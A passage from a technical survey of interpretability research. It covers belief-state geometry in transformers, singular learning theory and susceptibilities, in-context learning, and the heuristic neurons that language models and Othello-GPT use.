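With three hidden states, the beliefs are points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues predicted that the activations of a network trained only to predict the next token would contain this arrangement of points, and that a linear map would recover it. Keeping more than the next-token probabilities helps such a network because two beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. A network that merged them would make worse predictions later.

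They first tested a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The correct beliefs about its hidden state are points in a triangle, and together they form a fractal. They trained a transformer on the process and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional residual stream to these beliefs. The fractal appeared in the regression's output and became sharper during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it does not produce a fractal from just any data.

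In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other, as they do in the two-state example, where the probability of a 1 is 0.1 + 0.8p. The fractal could therefore represent only the predictions. To separate the two, Shai and colleagues also used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-token predictions, R² was 0.31. The full arrangement of beliefs appeared only when they combined the activations from all layers.

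A transformer built by hand can solve the same task without a linear belief geometry, so the linear geometry in trained networks is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of solving the task. But Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates.

### How attention approximates the update

Exact updating is sequential, because the effect of a token depends on the belief before it, but an attention layer handles all the tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that the layer can instead start from the belief one would have with no evidence and add a correction computed separately for each token.

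In the two-state example, a 1 that has just appeared adds 0.24 to the starting value of 0.5. Because the state may switch, this adjustment is multiplied by 0.6 for each further step back, so a 1 one step earlier adds 0.144 and a 1 two steps earlier adds 0.086. Adding the adjustments for two 1s in a row gives 0.884 instead of the correct 0.777, and for four it gives 1.02, which is too large to be a probability. The sum therefore needs a nonlinear correction.

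Piotrowski and colleagues found these separate roles for attention and the MLP in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The attention weights depended almost entirely on the distance between tokens and decayed exponentially at the predicted rate. The vectors that attention added for the three tokens pointed towards the three corners of the belief triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of separate corrections and differed visibly from the correct beliefs. The MLP then stretched and compressed this fractal into the correct one. The theory fitted best when the tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state.

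It also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If the two-state process switched with probability 0.8, the multiplier would be −0.6 and a token's influence would change sign at every step, but attention weights can't be negative. For versions of Mess3 with a negative multiplier, transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions. Transformers with two heads used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones. The belief geometry alone could not have shown this. Piotrowski and colleagues could not fully explain the MLP's role, and they studied only one family of processes.

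### Several hidden processes at once

Realistic text depends on many hidden variables, and the number of joint states grows quickly with the number of variables. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 numbers (the probabilities sum to 1, so the last follows from the others). If the processes stay independent once we know the tokens, five separate beliefs with two numbers each are enough.

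Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five such processes. They combined the processes' outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. A joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance. The trained network needed 11, close to the 10 that separate beliefs would need, and it kept the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

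The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so keeping a separate belief about each process loses information. Early in training, the networks' representations still had about 10 dimensions. With little noise they stayed at that size, and with more noise they later expanded. Training therefore seems to favour separate beliefs even when they are not quite right.

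*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that react to each other's outputs. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers also replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way from no effect to the best possible result. The intervention didn't work on every process they tried.

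Whether beliefs stay separate also depends on what the network observes. In one experiment, the correct beliefs needed 8 dimensions when the data included both agents' outputs, but about 22 when the data omitted one agent's outputs. The trained networks also used more dimensions in the second case. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as interacting agents, often in several ways. Which description a network will use is still an open question.

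### Beliefs in language models

All these networks were tested on the process they were trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues instead gave six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the 40 processes themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen those 30 before. Each model had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt.

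Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, compared with nearly zero for shuffled or random beliefs. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-token probabilities did. In Mess3 they did not, which is what the theory requires.

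Replacing the belief in the last ten positions moved the model's output towards the prediction that the new belief implied. The effect was strongest in the last third of the layers, where the resulting predictions were often about as accurate as the model's normal ones. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. But the belief includes next-token probabilities, which may account for some or all of the change.

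A high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks. In most families, activations predicted the beliefs one would calculate from the latest letters surprisingly well even when the letters were independent of one another. It is therefore more informative to compare R² with its value in such controls, and for some versions of the processes the difference disappeared. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could predict well.

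Models represent some beliefs along curves rather than straight lines. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As the average of the numbers changed from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a curve. Moving the activations halfway along a straight line from those for 300 to those for 700 gave the model's predictions the right average but far too wide a spread. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value. When the average switched from 300 to 700 partway through a prompt, the model's predicted average adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

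The evidence from ordinary text is weaker because nobody knows the correct hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by having a language model write text while steering it along one of eight feature directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to a neighbour. A small transformer trained on the text represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and only 0.08 from having learned how the active direction changes. The difference disappeared in text before the first change, where learning the ring structure can't help.

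In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might represent beliefs about natural hidden variables, such as grammatical person. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position in the simplex predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature on at least one set of samples. But when Levinson used the groups to steer the model's text, most did no better than random groups of features.

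### Learning from examples in the prompt

A prompt can also contain examples of a function the model has never seen. In-context learning is the ability to use such examples without changing any weights. One hypothesis is that the layers run a standard learning algorithm on the examples.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model must predict y for x = 3. Gradient descent could fit the formula y = wx, starting from w = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient is −5, so a step of size 0.2 changes w to 1 and the prediction to 3. Attention without the softmax can compute the same prediction. With 3 as the query, 1 and 2 as keys, and 2 and 4 as values, it gives 0.2 × (3×1×2 + 3×2×4)/2 = 3. Further layers can compute further steps. The next two change w to 1.5 and then 1.75, so the prediction approaches 6.

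Ahn and colleagues proved that a single layer of softmax-free attention achieves its lowest average loss on random problems of this kind by carrying out one step of gradient descent, with the gradient rescaled to suit the distribution of the data. Their results for deeper networks are more limited. With restricted weights, some networks that take one step per layer are critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, but this doesn't guarantee that training ends there.

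Ordinary transformers with softmax can do better than one step of gradient descent. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a 16-layer transformer on linear functions of eight variables. Its predictions were close to those of ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting weights exactly (w = 2 in the example), and much further from those of a single gradient step. Shallower networks and networks given noisier data matched other methods, while large networks approached the Bayesian answer. The algorithm can't be identified from matching predictions alone, because enough steps of gradient descent also lead to the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues could decode the fitted weights from late layers, but only with a non-linear probe, and they describe this evidence as preliminary.

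### Tracking a belief without the update rule

A prompt sampled from a hidden Markov process combines both problems, since the model must learn the process and track its state. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with several known prediction methods on 75 such processes. The models often came close to the best possible predictions, but no single method matched the models on every process and prompt length. The comparison ruled out one classical method, which repeatedly re-estimates the parameters of the process. Two of the three remaining candidates predict from the last few tokens, and the third builds an update rule from statistics of short sequences.

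Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov process. Its attention focused on a few recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched the best linear predictor for a window of eight. This resembles Piotrowski and colleagues' finding, because a sum of separate corrections for recent tokens is also a linear function of those tokens. Neither network needs to calculate each belief from the previous one.

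A belief geometry shows what a network tracks, but several procedures can produce almost the same geometry. In the two-state example, the last two tokens of a long sequence determine p to within 0.08. A network that used only the last few tokens would therefore arrange its activations much like one that applied Bayes' rule at every step. The two networks would differ on processes where an old token still matters, such as the sentiment task, where the first word of a review counts as much as the last.

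Intervening on the activations helps distinguish the candidates only if researchers choose the right layer. Dai and colleagues decoded information about an algorithm from early layers of the pretrained models, but later layers bypassed that information.

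## Programs as points in a smooth space

To claim that a network uses one procedure rather than another, we need a way to tell the two apart. This is easy for classical programs because they are discrete. Replacing "less than" with "greater than" in one line gives a different program, which may behave quite differently. But a network's weights vary continuously, and its outputs vary continuously with them. We can move gradually from weights that implement one mechanism to weights that implement another, with no natural point at which the mechanism changes.

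The ReLU network for four-bit parity computes s − 2ReLU(s−1) + 2ReLU(s−2) − 2ReLU(s−3), where s is the number of ones. If we lower the weight a on ReLU(s−2) from 2 to 0, the outputs for three and four ones change smoothly, as a − 1 and 2a − 4. At a = 0, the network has lost a neuron. But at a = 0.001 its outputs are already within 0.002 of their final values, so any cut-off for when the neuron no longer counts as part of the network would be arbitrary.

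Comparing functions instead of weights doesn't help, since a lookup table and a set of rotations can give the same sums modulo 113.

### Degeneracy

Whether the neuron's threshold affects the network's outputs does change abruptly when a reaches 0. Moving the threshold from 2 to 2.1 changes the outputs at any other value of a, but has no effect at a = 0, because nothing uses the neuron's output. This is an example of a degeneracy, a direction in which the weights can change without changing the network's behaviour, at least to first order.

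Dead neurons, which never fire on any input, also produce degeneracies. If no input has more than three ones, ReLU(s−3) is always 0 and its outgoing weight can take any value. The network then behaves like a smaller one without that neuron. A network's effective size can therefore depend on the values of its weights, even when the number of weights is fixed. It also depends on the data, since the same neuron is needed once inputs can have four ones.

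Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, is the statistical theory of models with degeneracies. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which a model is regular at a given parameter setting if its Fisher information matrix is positive-definite there, and singular otherwise. If the matrix is positive-definite, every small change in the parameters alters the predictions to first order. Neural networks of almost every architecture are singular.

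The theory measures degeneracy with the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. If there is one weight w and the loss is w², the loss is below ε when w is within √ε of 0, so λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, λ = ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. For ε = 0.0001, w can be up to 0.01 from the solution if the loss is w², and up to 0.1 if it is w⁴. With ten weights of each kind, the w⁴ solution takes up 10 billion times as much space as the w² solution.

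### Why a Bayesian learner prefers degenerate solutions

A Bayesian learner begins with a probability distribution over all weight settings (the prior) and updates it on the data. After n examples, it has multiplied the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss, and rescaled the results to sum to one. The outcome is the posterior. How much of it ends up near a particular solution depends on the solution's loss and on how much low-loss space surrounds it. For large n, Watanabe's formula makes this share roughly proportional to

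e^(−nL) × n^(−λ).

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ has the higher posterior probability. After 1,000 examples, a solution with λ = 2 is about 1,000 times as probable as one with λ = 3. *Patterning* (2026) accordingly treats λ as the quantity that determines which of several equally accurate algorithms is most probable under the posterior.

The posterior can even favor a degenerate solution over a more accurate one when there are few training examples. Suppose the degenerate solution's loss is higher by 0.01 per example but its λ is lower by 2. The posterior favors it until 0.01n exceeds 2 log n, at about 1,500 examples, and then shifts to the more accurate solution.

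Something similar happens with ordinary programs. *From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the interpretability company Goodfire, considers programs stored in strings of a fixed length, say 100 bits. A program that needs only 20 bits leaves 80 that can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ strings run it. A program that needs 30 bits has 2⁷⁰ such strings. A string chosen at random is therefore 1,024 times as likely to run the shorter program, without any added rule favouring short programs. Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that no computer can run exactly, relies on this preference. It is not known whether random weights favour short programs in the same way. The post conjectures that they might for some architectures but probably not for all, and it leaves the case of transformers with chain of thought unproved.

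### Turing machines with noisy instructions

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, apply this theory to Turing machines, whose mechanisms we know exactly. They replace the three instructions in each entry of a machine's table (what to write, which state to enter and which way to move) with probability distributions over the possible instructions. An ordinary machine puts all the probability on one choice for each instruction, so ordinary machines are the corners of a smooth space, and noisy machines fill the space between them. When a universal machine runs a noisy table, it samples the instructions again each time it uses an entry, so it may misread the entry at one step and read it correctly at the next.

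A simplified version adds noise to one entry in the transition table of the two-state parity machine. When the machine reads a 1 in the state "even", it should move to "odd", but with probability e it stays in "even". On the input 1011, the correct run uses this entry twice, and a single mistake at either point makes the answer wrong. The probability of a wrong answer is 2e − 2e² + e³, or about 0.0198 for e = 0.01. On the input 0000, the machine never uses the entry, so the noise doesn't affect the answer.

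For each entry and each input, Murfet and Troiani count the single mistakes that would make the answer wrong. They call this count an influence function, and here its value is 2 for 1011 and 0 for 0000. The loss they analyse is the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs. It is zero for a machine that solves the task, and its curvature around that machine depends only on the influence functions. The curvature for any two entries comes from multiplying their influences on each input and averaging the products. It has no flat directions exactly when every entry affects the answers in an independent way. Murfet and Troiani argue that typical machines are far from meeting this condition, and that the overlaps between entries' influences reflect how the machine works.

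Error correction is one example. Suppose a machine carries out an unreliable step three times and takes a majority vote. If each attempt fails with probability e, the vote gives the wrong result only when at least two attempts fail, which has probability of about 3e². The loss then grows like 9e⁴ instead of e², and this direction contributes ¼ to λ instead of ½. The entries that run the vote can fail too, so voting doesn't always lower λ.

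Two machines that always give the same answers can therefore have different values of λ, and a Bayesian learner will eventually give more weight to one of them. That machine is not necessarily the one a programmer would consider simplest, because extra steps that absorb mistakes can make a machine more degenerate.

This approach describes the shape of the loss around a point rather than which region the point lies in, so it doesn't supply the missing boundary between mechanisms. The shape also depends on some of the researcher's choices, including which universal machine runs the table, how it handles noise and how many steps it runs.

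### Measuring how each instruction responds

λ is a single number, so it can't describe a mechanism in detail. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar et al., 2026) uses a finer measurement called susceptibility. It measures how strongly one entry in the machine's table responds when one input is made slightly more common, much as a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly its magnetisation responds to a small external field.

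To define it, take a machine that solves the task and consider the noisy machines near it, giving more weight to those with lower loss. Let φ be the loss when only the chosen entry is noisy and the rest of the table is exact. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as input x becomes more common, up to a constant factor. It equals

χ = −Cov(φ, h² − H),

where Cov is the covariance over the noisy machines, h is the probability of a wrong answer on x, and H is the average of h² over all inputs. Repeating this for every input and entry gives a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each entry.

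Snikkers and colleagues studied finite automata, machines that read a string from left to right and never write. Their automata read strings made either of As and Bs or of 0s and 1s, and accept a string if it contains an A or a 0. Each has a start state, two intermediate states, an accepting state and a rejecting state. One solution is to stay in the start state while reading Bs and 1s, go to one intermediate state on an A or a 0, and go to the other if the input ends first. Accepted and rejected inputs then share no states after the start state. Snikkers and colleagues call such a machine path-separable. In other solutions, an accepted string such as BBA passes through states that rejected strings also use.

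They prove that path separation leaves a mark on the matrix. Consider the block whose rows are the accepted inputs and whose columns are the entries for states on the rejecting side. In a path-separable machine this block has rank at most 2, which means that all its columns are combinations of two fixed columns. The reason is that an accepted input never consults those entries, so noise in them can't cause a wrong answer on that input. The product of φ and h² then averages to zero, and the formula reduces to

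χ = ⟨φ⟩⟨h²⟩ + Cov(φ, H),

where angle brackets denote averages. The first term is a number for the entry times a number for the input, and the second is the same for every input. Each column is therefore a multiple of one fixed column plus a constant. The same argument works for rejected inputs and entries on the accepting side.

A second theorem concerns symmetry. The task stays the same if we swap A with 0 and B with 1. Some machines treat the two alphabets identically, so the swap leaves their tables unchanged. Others use one intermediate state for letters and the other for digits, and their tables are unchanged if we also swap those two states. In both cases, reordering the rows and columns of the susceptibility matrix to match the swap leaves it unchanged, provided that the input distribution, the prior and the universal machine treat the swapped symbols alike.

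To test both results, Snikkers and colleagues used all 28 inputs of one to three symbols. An automaton of this kind has 15 entries, each set to one of five states. This gives about 30.5 billion automata, of which 18,980,499 solve the task. Many of these differ only in entries they never use. The researchers gave those entries a standard value, which left 38,019 automata, and estimated a susceptibility matrix for each by random sampling.

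An automaton was path-separable exactly when its states could be divided so that both blocks had rank at most 2. The theorem guarantees one direction of this equivalence, and the other is an empirical finding. The two cases were easy to tell apart numerically. A matrix of rank 2 has a third singular value of zero, and the estimated value was at most 0.00000007 of the largest one in the path-separable blocks, but typically about half the largest in the blocks that exceeded the bound.

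When the researchers plotted the automata along the directions in which the matrices varied most, the symmetries appeared as reflections. Swapping the symbols in an automaton's table moved it approximately to its mirror image. The median distance between the swapped automaton and the mirror image was 0.06, compared with 1.42 between random pairs.

These automata are tiny, their tables are known, and the researchers chose in advance which properties to look for. It is much easier to check whether an automaton is path-separable by running it and listing the states it visits. The experiment was a successful calibration of the method. Structure that no theorem had predicted was harder to interpret. To explain the finer clusters of automata, Snikkers and colleagues searched by trial and error for rules about the table entries, which nobody could do for a network whose program is unknown.

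### Susceptibilities in language models

In a language model, the components are usually attention heads and the inputs are tokens in context. A susceptibility measures how a head responds when a given token becomes slightly more common after a given text. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and applied it to a transformer with 3 million parameters, where it distinguished the heads that continue repeated patterns from the others.

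In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They grouped tokens that produced similar responses across the attention heads, which gave 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used to mark italics, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

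About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. Autoencoders analyse activations, whereas susceptibilities come from perturbing weights, so this agreement is evidence that the clusters are real. The clusters also stayed together when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But searching the larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the drop suggests that the method loses resolution as models grow.

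A more demanding test compares the geometry with a circuit found by other means. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran this test on Pythia-1B with strings of nested brackets. Using ablations, patching and probes, they assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. If the geometry of the loss reflects the mechanism, the components that matter most for the task should have the most tightly constrained weights. At the end of training, the components' rankings by estimated λ and by ablation effect had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified a circuit.

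They also followed every component through 154 training checkpoints. The median correlation between changes in the curvature of the loss around a component's weights and changes in its ablation effect was 0.51. It was almost as high (0.50) when they replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median effect over all components, so most of the correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is conceptually closer to λ, was more specific to each component. It tracked the ablation effect fairly well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component mostly grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't change the count.

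A much simpler measurement tracked the effect of ablation better than either. The researchers scaled a component's output slightly and measured how much the model's predictions changed. On this task, that change had a correlation of 0.97 with the ablation effect, and once they accounted for it, the curvature of the weights added almost no information. The high correlation is perhaps unsurprising, since scaling an output down slightly is a mild ablation.

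### Estimating the geometry

Researchers cannot calculate λ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by taking gradient steps with added random noise, which makes the weights wander around the trained solution, and recording the loss along the way. *Structural Inference* names the quality of this sampling as its main limitation, and Ji and colleagues found that the problem is serious in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer came from the neighbourhood they were supposed to measure. Keeping the samples close enough to the trained solution to preserve the predictions made the estimate depend only on the prior.

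Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their own samples to weights that gave nearly the same predictions. For small displacements, the loss there matched a quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. Higher-order terms, like those that would reveal error correction in a Turing machine, were barely detectable. There was also no clear gap between constrained and free directions, so the count of constrained directions, and with it the model's effective size, kept rising as the measurement became more sensitive. Most directions in this model's weights seem to be constrained to varying degrees, whereas a neuron is either dead or not.

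### From Bayesian learners to gradient descent

The preference for degenerate solutions is a result about Bayesian learners, which in effect compare the volumes of all the solutions at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single setting of the weights downhill. It is plausible, but not proven, that the theory still applies to gradient descent. Networks learn well with many different optimisers and step sizes, so the shape of the loss may matter more than the method of descending it.

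In Schiffman's networks for modular addition, weight decay kept adding frequencies after the networks had solved the task. For a Bayesian learner, weight decay amounts to a choice of prior. Watanabe's formula leaves the prior out of its two main terms because the prior's influence fades as the number of training examples grows, so the formula can't account for a change in mechanism that weight decay causes.

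The theory also assumes a very large number of examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. *From SLT to AIT* derives a bound without either assumption. For any setting of the weights that predicts well, a Bayesian learner's total error exceeds that setting's error by at most the number of bits needed to specify the setting, plus a chosen tolerance. The number of bits is small if many other settings give nearly the same predictions on every possible input, so degeneracy still lowers the bound. This extends the theory to data unlike the training data, but the theory still covers only Bayesian learners.

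### Whether the geometry gives a readable mechanism

Even perfect knowledge of the geometry might not give a description people could use. Murfet and Troiani point out that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure, so their claim that geometry reflects it rests on examples. Path separation is the best-tested example, but at least 29,353 of the 38,019 automata have it, so learning that an automaton is path-separable still leaves tens of thousands of possible tables. The full susceptibility matrix narrows them down further, but its columns are already labelled with the table's entries, such as "reading A in the start state". In a language model the columns are attention heads, whose functions are part of what researchers want to find out. The clusters in Pythia-14M show that its heads respond differently to the two uses of an asterisk, but not how the model tells the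 two apart.

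## Many heuristics and no single algorithm

Most of the models of computation so far rest on the assumption that a trained network has a fairly short description in the right terms. But a large network might instead contain thousands of heuristics. A heuristic is a simple, local rule that applies to some inputs and makes certain outputs more likely, such as "if both numbers are even, favour even answers". The effects of these rules could add up to good answers without the network running any short program.

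Any computation can be written as a long enough list of rules, since a lookup table is such a list. The claim that a network uses many heuristics and no single algorithm is therefore informative only if the rules are simple enough to read and no much shorter description works as well.

### Sorting the neurons that do arithmetic

The best-known evidence comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each number is a single token, so the models don't receive the digits separately.

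The researchers first used patching to find the parts of the model that matter. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for the model to answer correctly.

They then recorded each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and plotted it as a heat map, with one number on each axis. Many of the maps had obvious patterns. For example, a neuron that responds to differences between 150 and 180 produces a diagonal band. The researchers defined five types of heuristic:

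- Range: one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in an interval.
- Modulo: one of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a particular remainder.
- Digit pattern: certain digits match, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- Identical operands: the two numbers are equal.
- Multiple results: the neuron favours a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type occurs only in division.

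An automatic procedure matched neurons to heuristics. If a heuristic applies to k prompts, the procedure takes the k prompts that activate the neuron most and checks whether the heuristic applies to at least 60% of them. It found a match for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The 60% threshold is easier to meet for broad heuristics than for narrow ones, because a neuron that fired at random would score about 50% on "the first number is even" but only about 8% on "the first number is divisible by 13".

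### Adding up the contributions

Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of suitable answers, while others pass information to later layers. A simplified example with three rules of equal strength shows how the scores can single out 158, the answer to 226 − 68:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
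| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 170 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each rule leaves many candidates, but only 158 satisfies all three. Without the rule about the last digit, every number from 150 to 160 would tie.

If the models work this way, removing one heuristic should do limited damage, mostly on the prompts where it applies. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on those prompts fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and the effect on other prompts was smaller. The researchers could also use a prompt's numbers and correct answer to predict which neurons the model needed for it. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

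The account explains the models' mistakes less well. The prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a shortage of applicable heuristics doesn't seem to explain its errors. The relevant neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's score on the prompts it got wrong, but this is close to restating that the model got the answer wrong.

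### What the heuristics leave unexplained

Knowing when a neuron fires doesn't tell us how it computes its condition. A neuron needs only a rough comparison of two numbers to detect that their difference is between 150 and 180, but the network has to combine the last digits of both numbers to detect that the difference ends in 8, which is already modular arithmetic.

Many neurons that look like separate heuristics may read from one shared structure, the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to the top 1% of neurons in GPT-J with a formula that combines straight lines with waves whose periods match the helix. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's values preserved about 75% of performance. They accept, though, that a model may combine several methods.

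Other work has also found more organisation than an unordered collection of rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate circuits for different digit positions and confirmed their roles with interventions. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit.

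*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether the same neurons handle the same problem written in symbols, in Python code and in words. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication.

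The formats therefore share the last stage of the computation. But the copied activations came from late layers of a run that had already computed the right answer, so the repair doesn't show where the failed run went wrong. The neurons' roles also varied, and on average only 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats.

### A network that plays Othello

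In the board game Othello, each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from sequences of earlier moves. Its top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time. A linear classifier can recover the state of each square from the network's activations, and editing this internal representation of the board changes which moves the network predicts.

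This shows that the network keeps track of the board, but not how it does so. In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported many local rules. For example, one neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The neuron applies the rule only in this part of the board.

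Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 of these arrangements. For instance, a move to a corner can trap between one and six discs in any of three directions, which gives 18 arrangements. Neurons in three layers detected about 75% of the arrangements almost perfectly. In most of the relevant layers, silencing one such neuron lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average, which suggests that many neurons contribute to each prediction.

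The rule about trapping discs generates all 1,036 arrangements, so the long list has a short description. This resembles a uniform circuit family, where one short algorithm produces all the circuits. We should therefore judge whether a network has a short description by the length of the shortest text that generates its rules, not by the number of rules. The A4 rule is harder to compress, because it doesn't follow exactly from the rules of the game and has no equivalent on other squares.

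The heuristics may also reflect the architecture. A person updates the previous board position after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and completes its internal board in the later ones. Early layers can't read the completed board from the previous move, so the network can't track a whole game by updating the board one move at a time. A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that local rules may be close to the best solution available to this architecture.

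### Computations without a shortcut

Heuristics like these can at least be read one at a time. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, argues that much of what a trained network does may have no readable explanation at all. Wolfram has long studied simple rules with complicated results. One of them, Rule 30, updates a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of these holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first five rows are:

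```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Wolfram conjectures that there is no general way to predict later rows without computing all the rows before them. He calls this computational irreducibility. In 2024 he trained simple systems made of such rules by keeping random changes that improved their output. He concluded that machine learning assembles pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit the task, much as a builder makes a wall from irregular stones.

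A computation can be irreducible and still have a short description. The cellular automaton Rule 30 takes one sentence to state, but we can't foresee its results without running it. A large set of heuristics, by contrast, takes a long time to list, though each one may be easy to predict. Wolfram's argument can't hold for every trained network, because training sometimes produces a mechanism that people can explain, such as the rotations some networks use for modular addition.

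A weaker and more plausible claim is that some useful heuristics may have no explanation beyond their success on the data. Training keeps rules that reduce error, whether or not there is an explanation of why they work. When Nikankin and colleagues inspected the arithmetic neurons that their procedure couldn't classify, they found no clear patterns. These neurons may compute something inexplicable, or the researchers may not have thought of the right categories.

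### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network may also learn separate mechanisms for something one mechanism could handle. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces and tangle those pieces with unrelated ones. The paper calls the result a fractured entangled representation and contrasts it with a unified factored representation, in which each capability appears once and can change without disturbing the others.

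Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden neuron's activations can be drawn as a picture the same way.

The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one, then trained a second network with the same architecture from random weights to draw the same skull.

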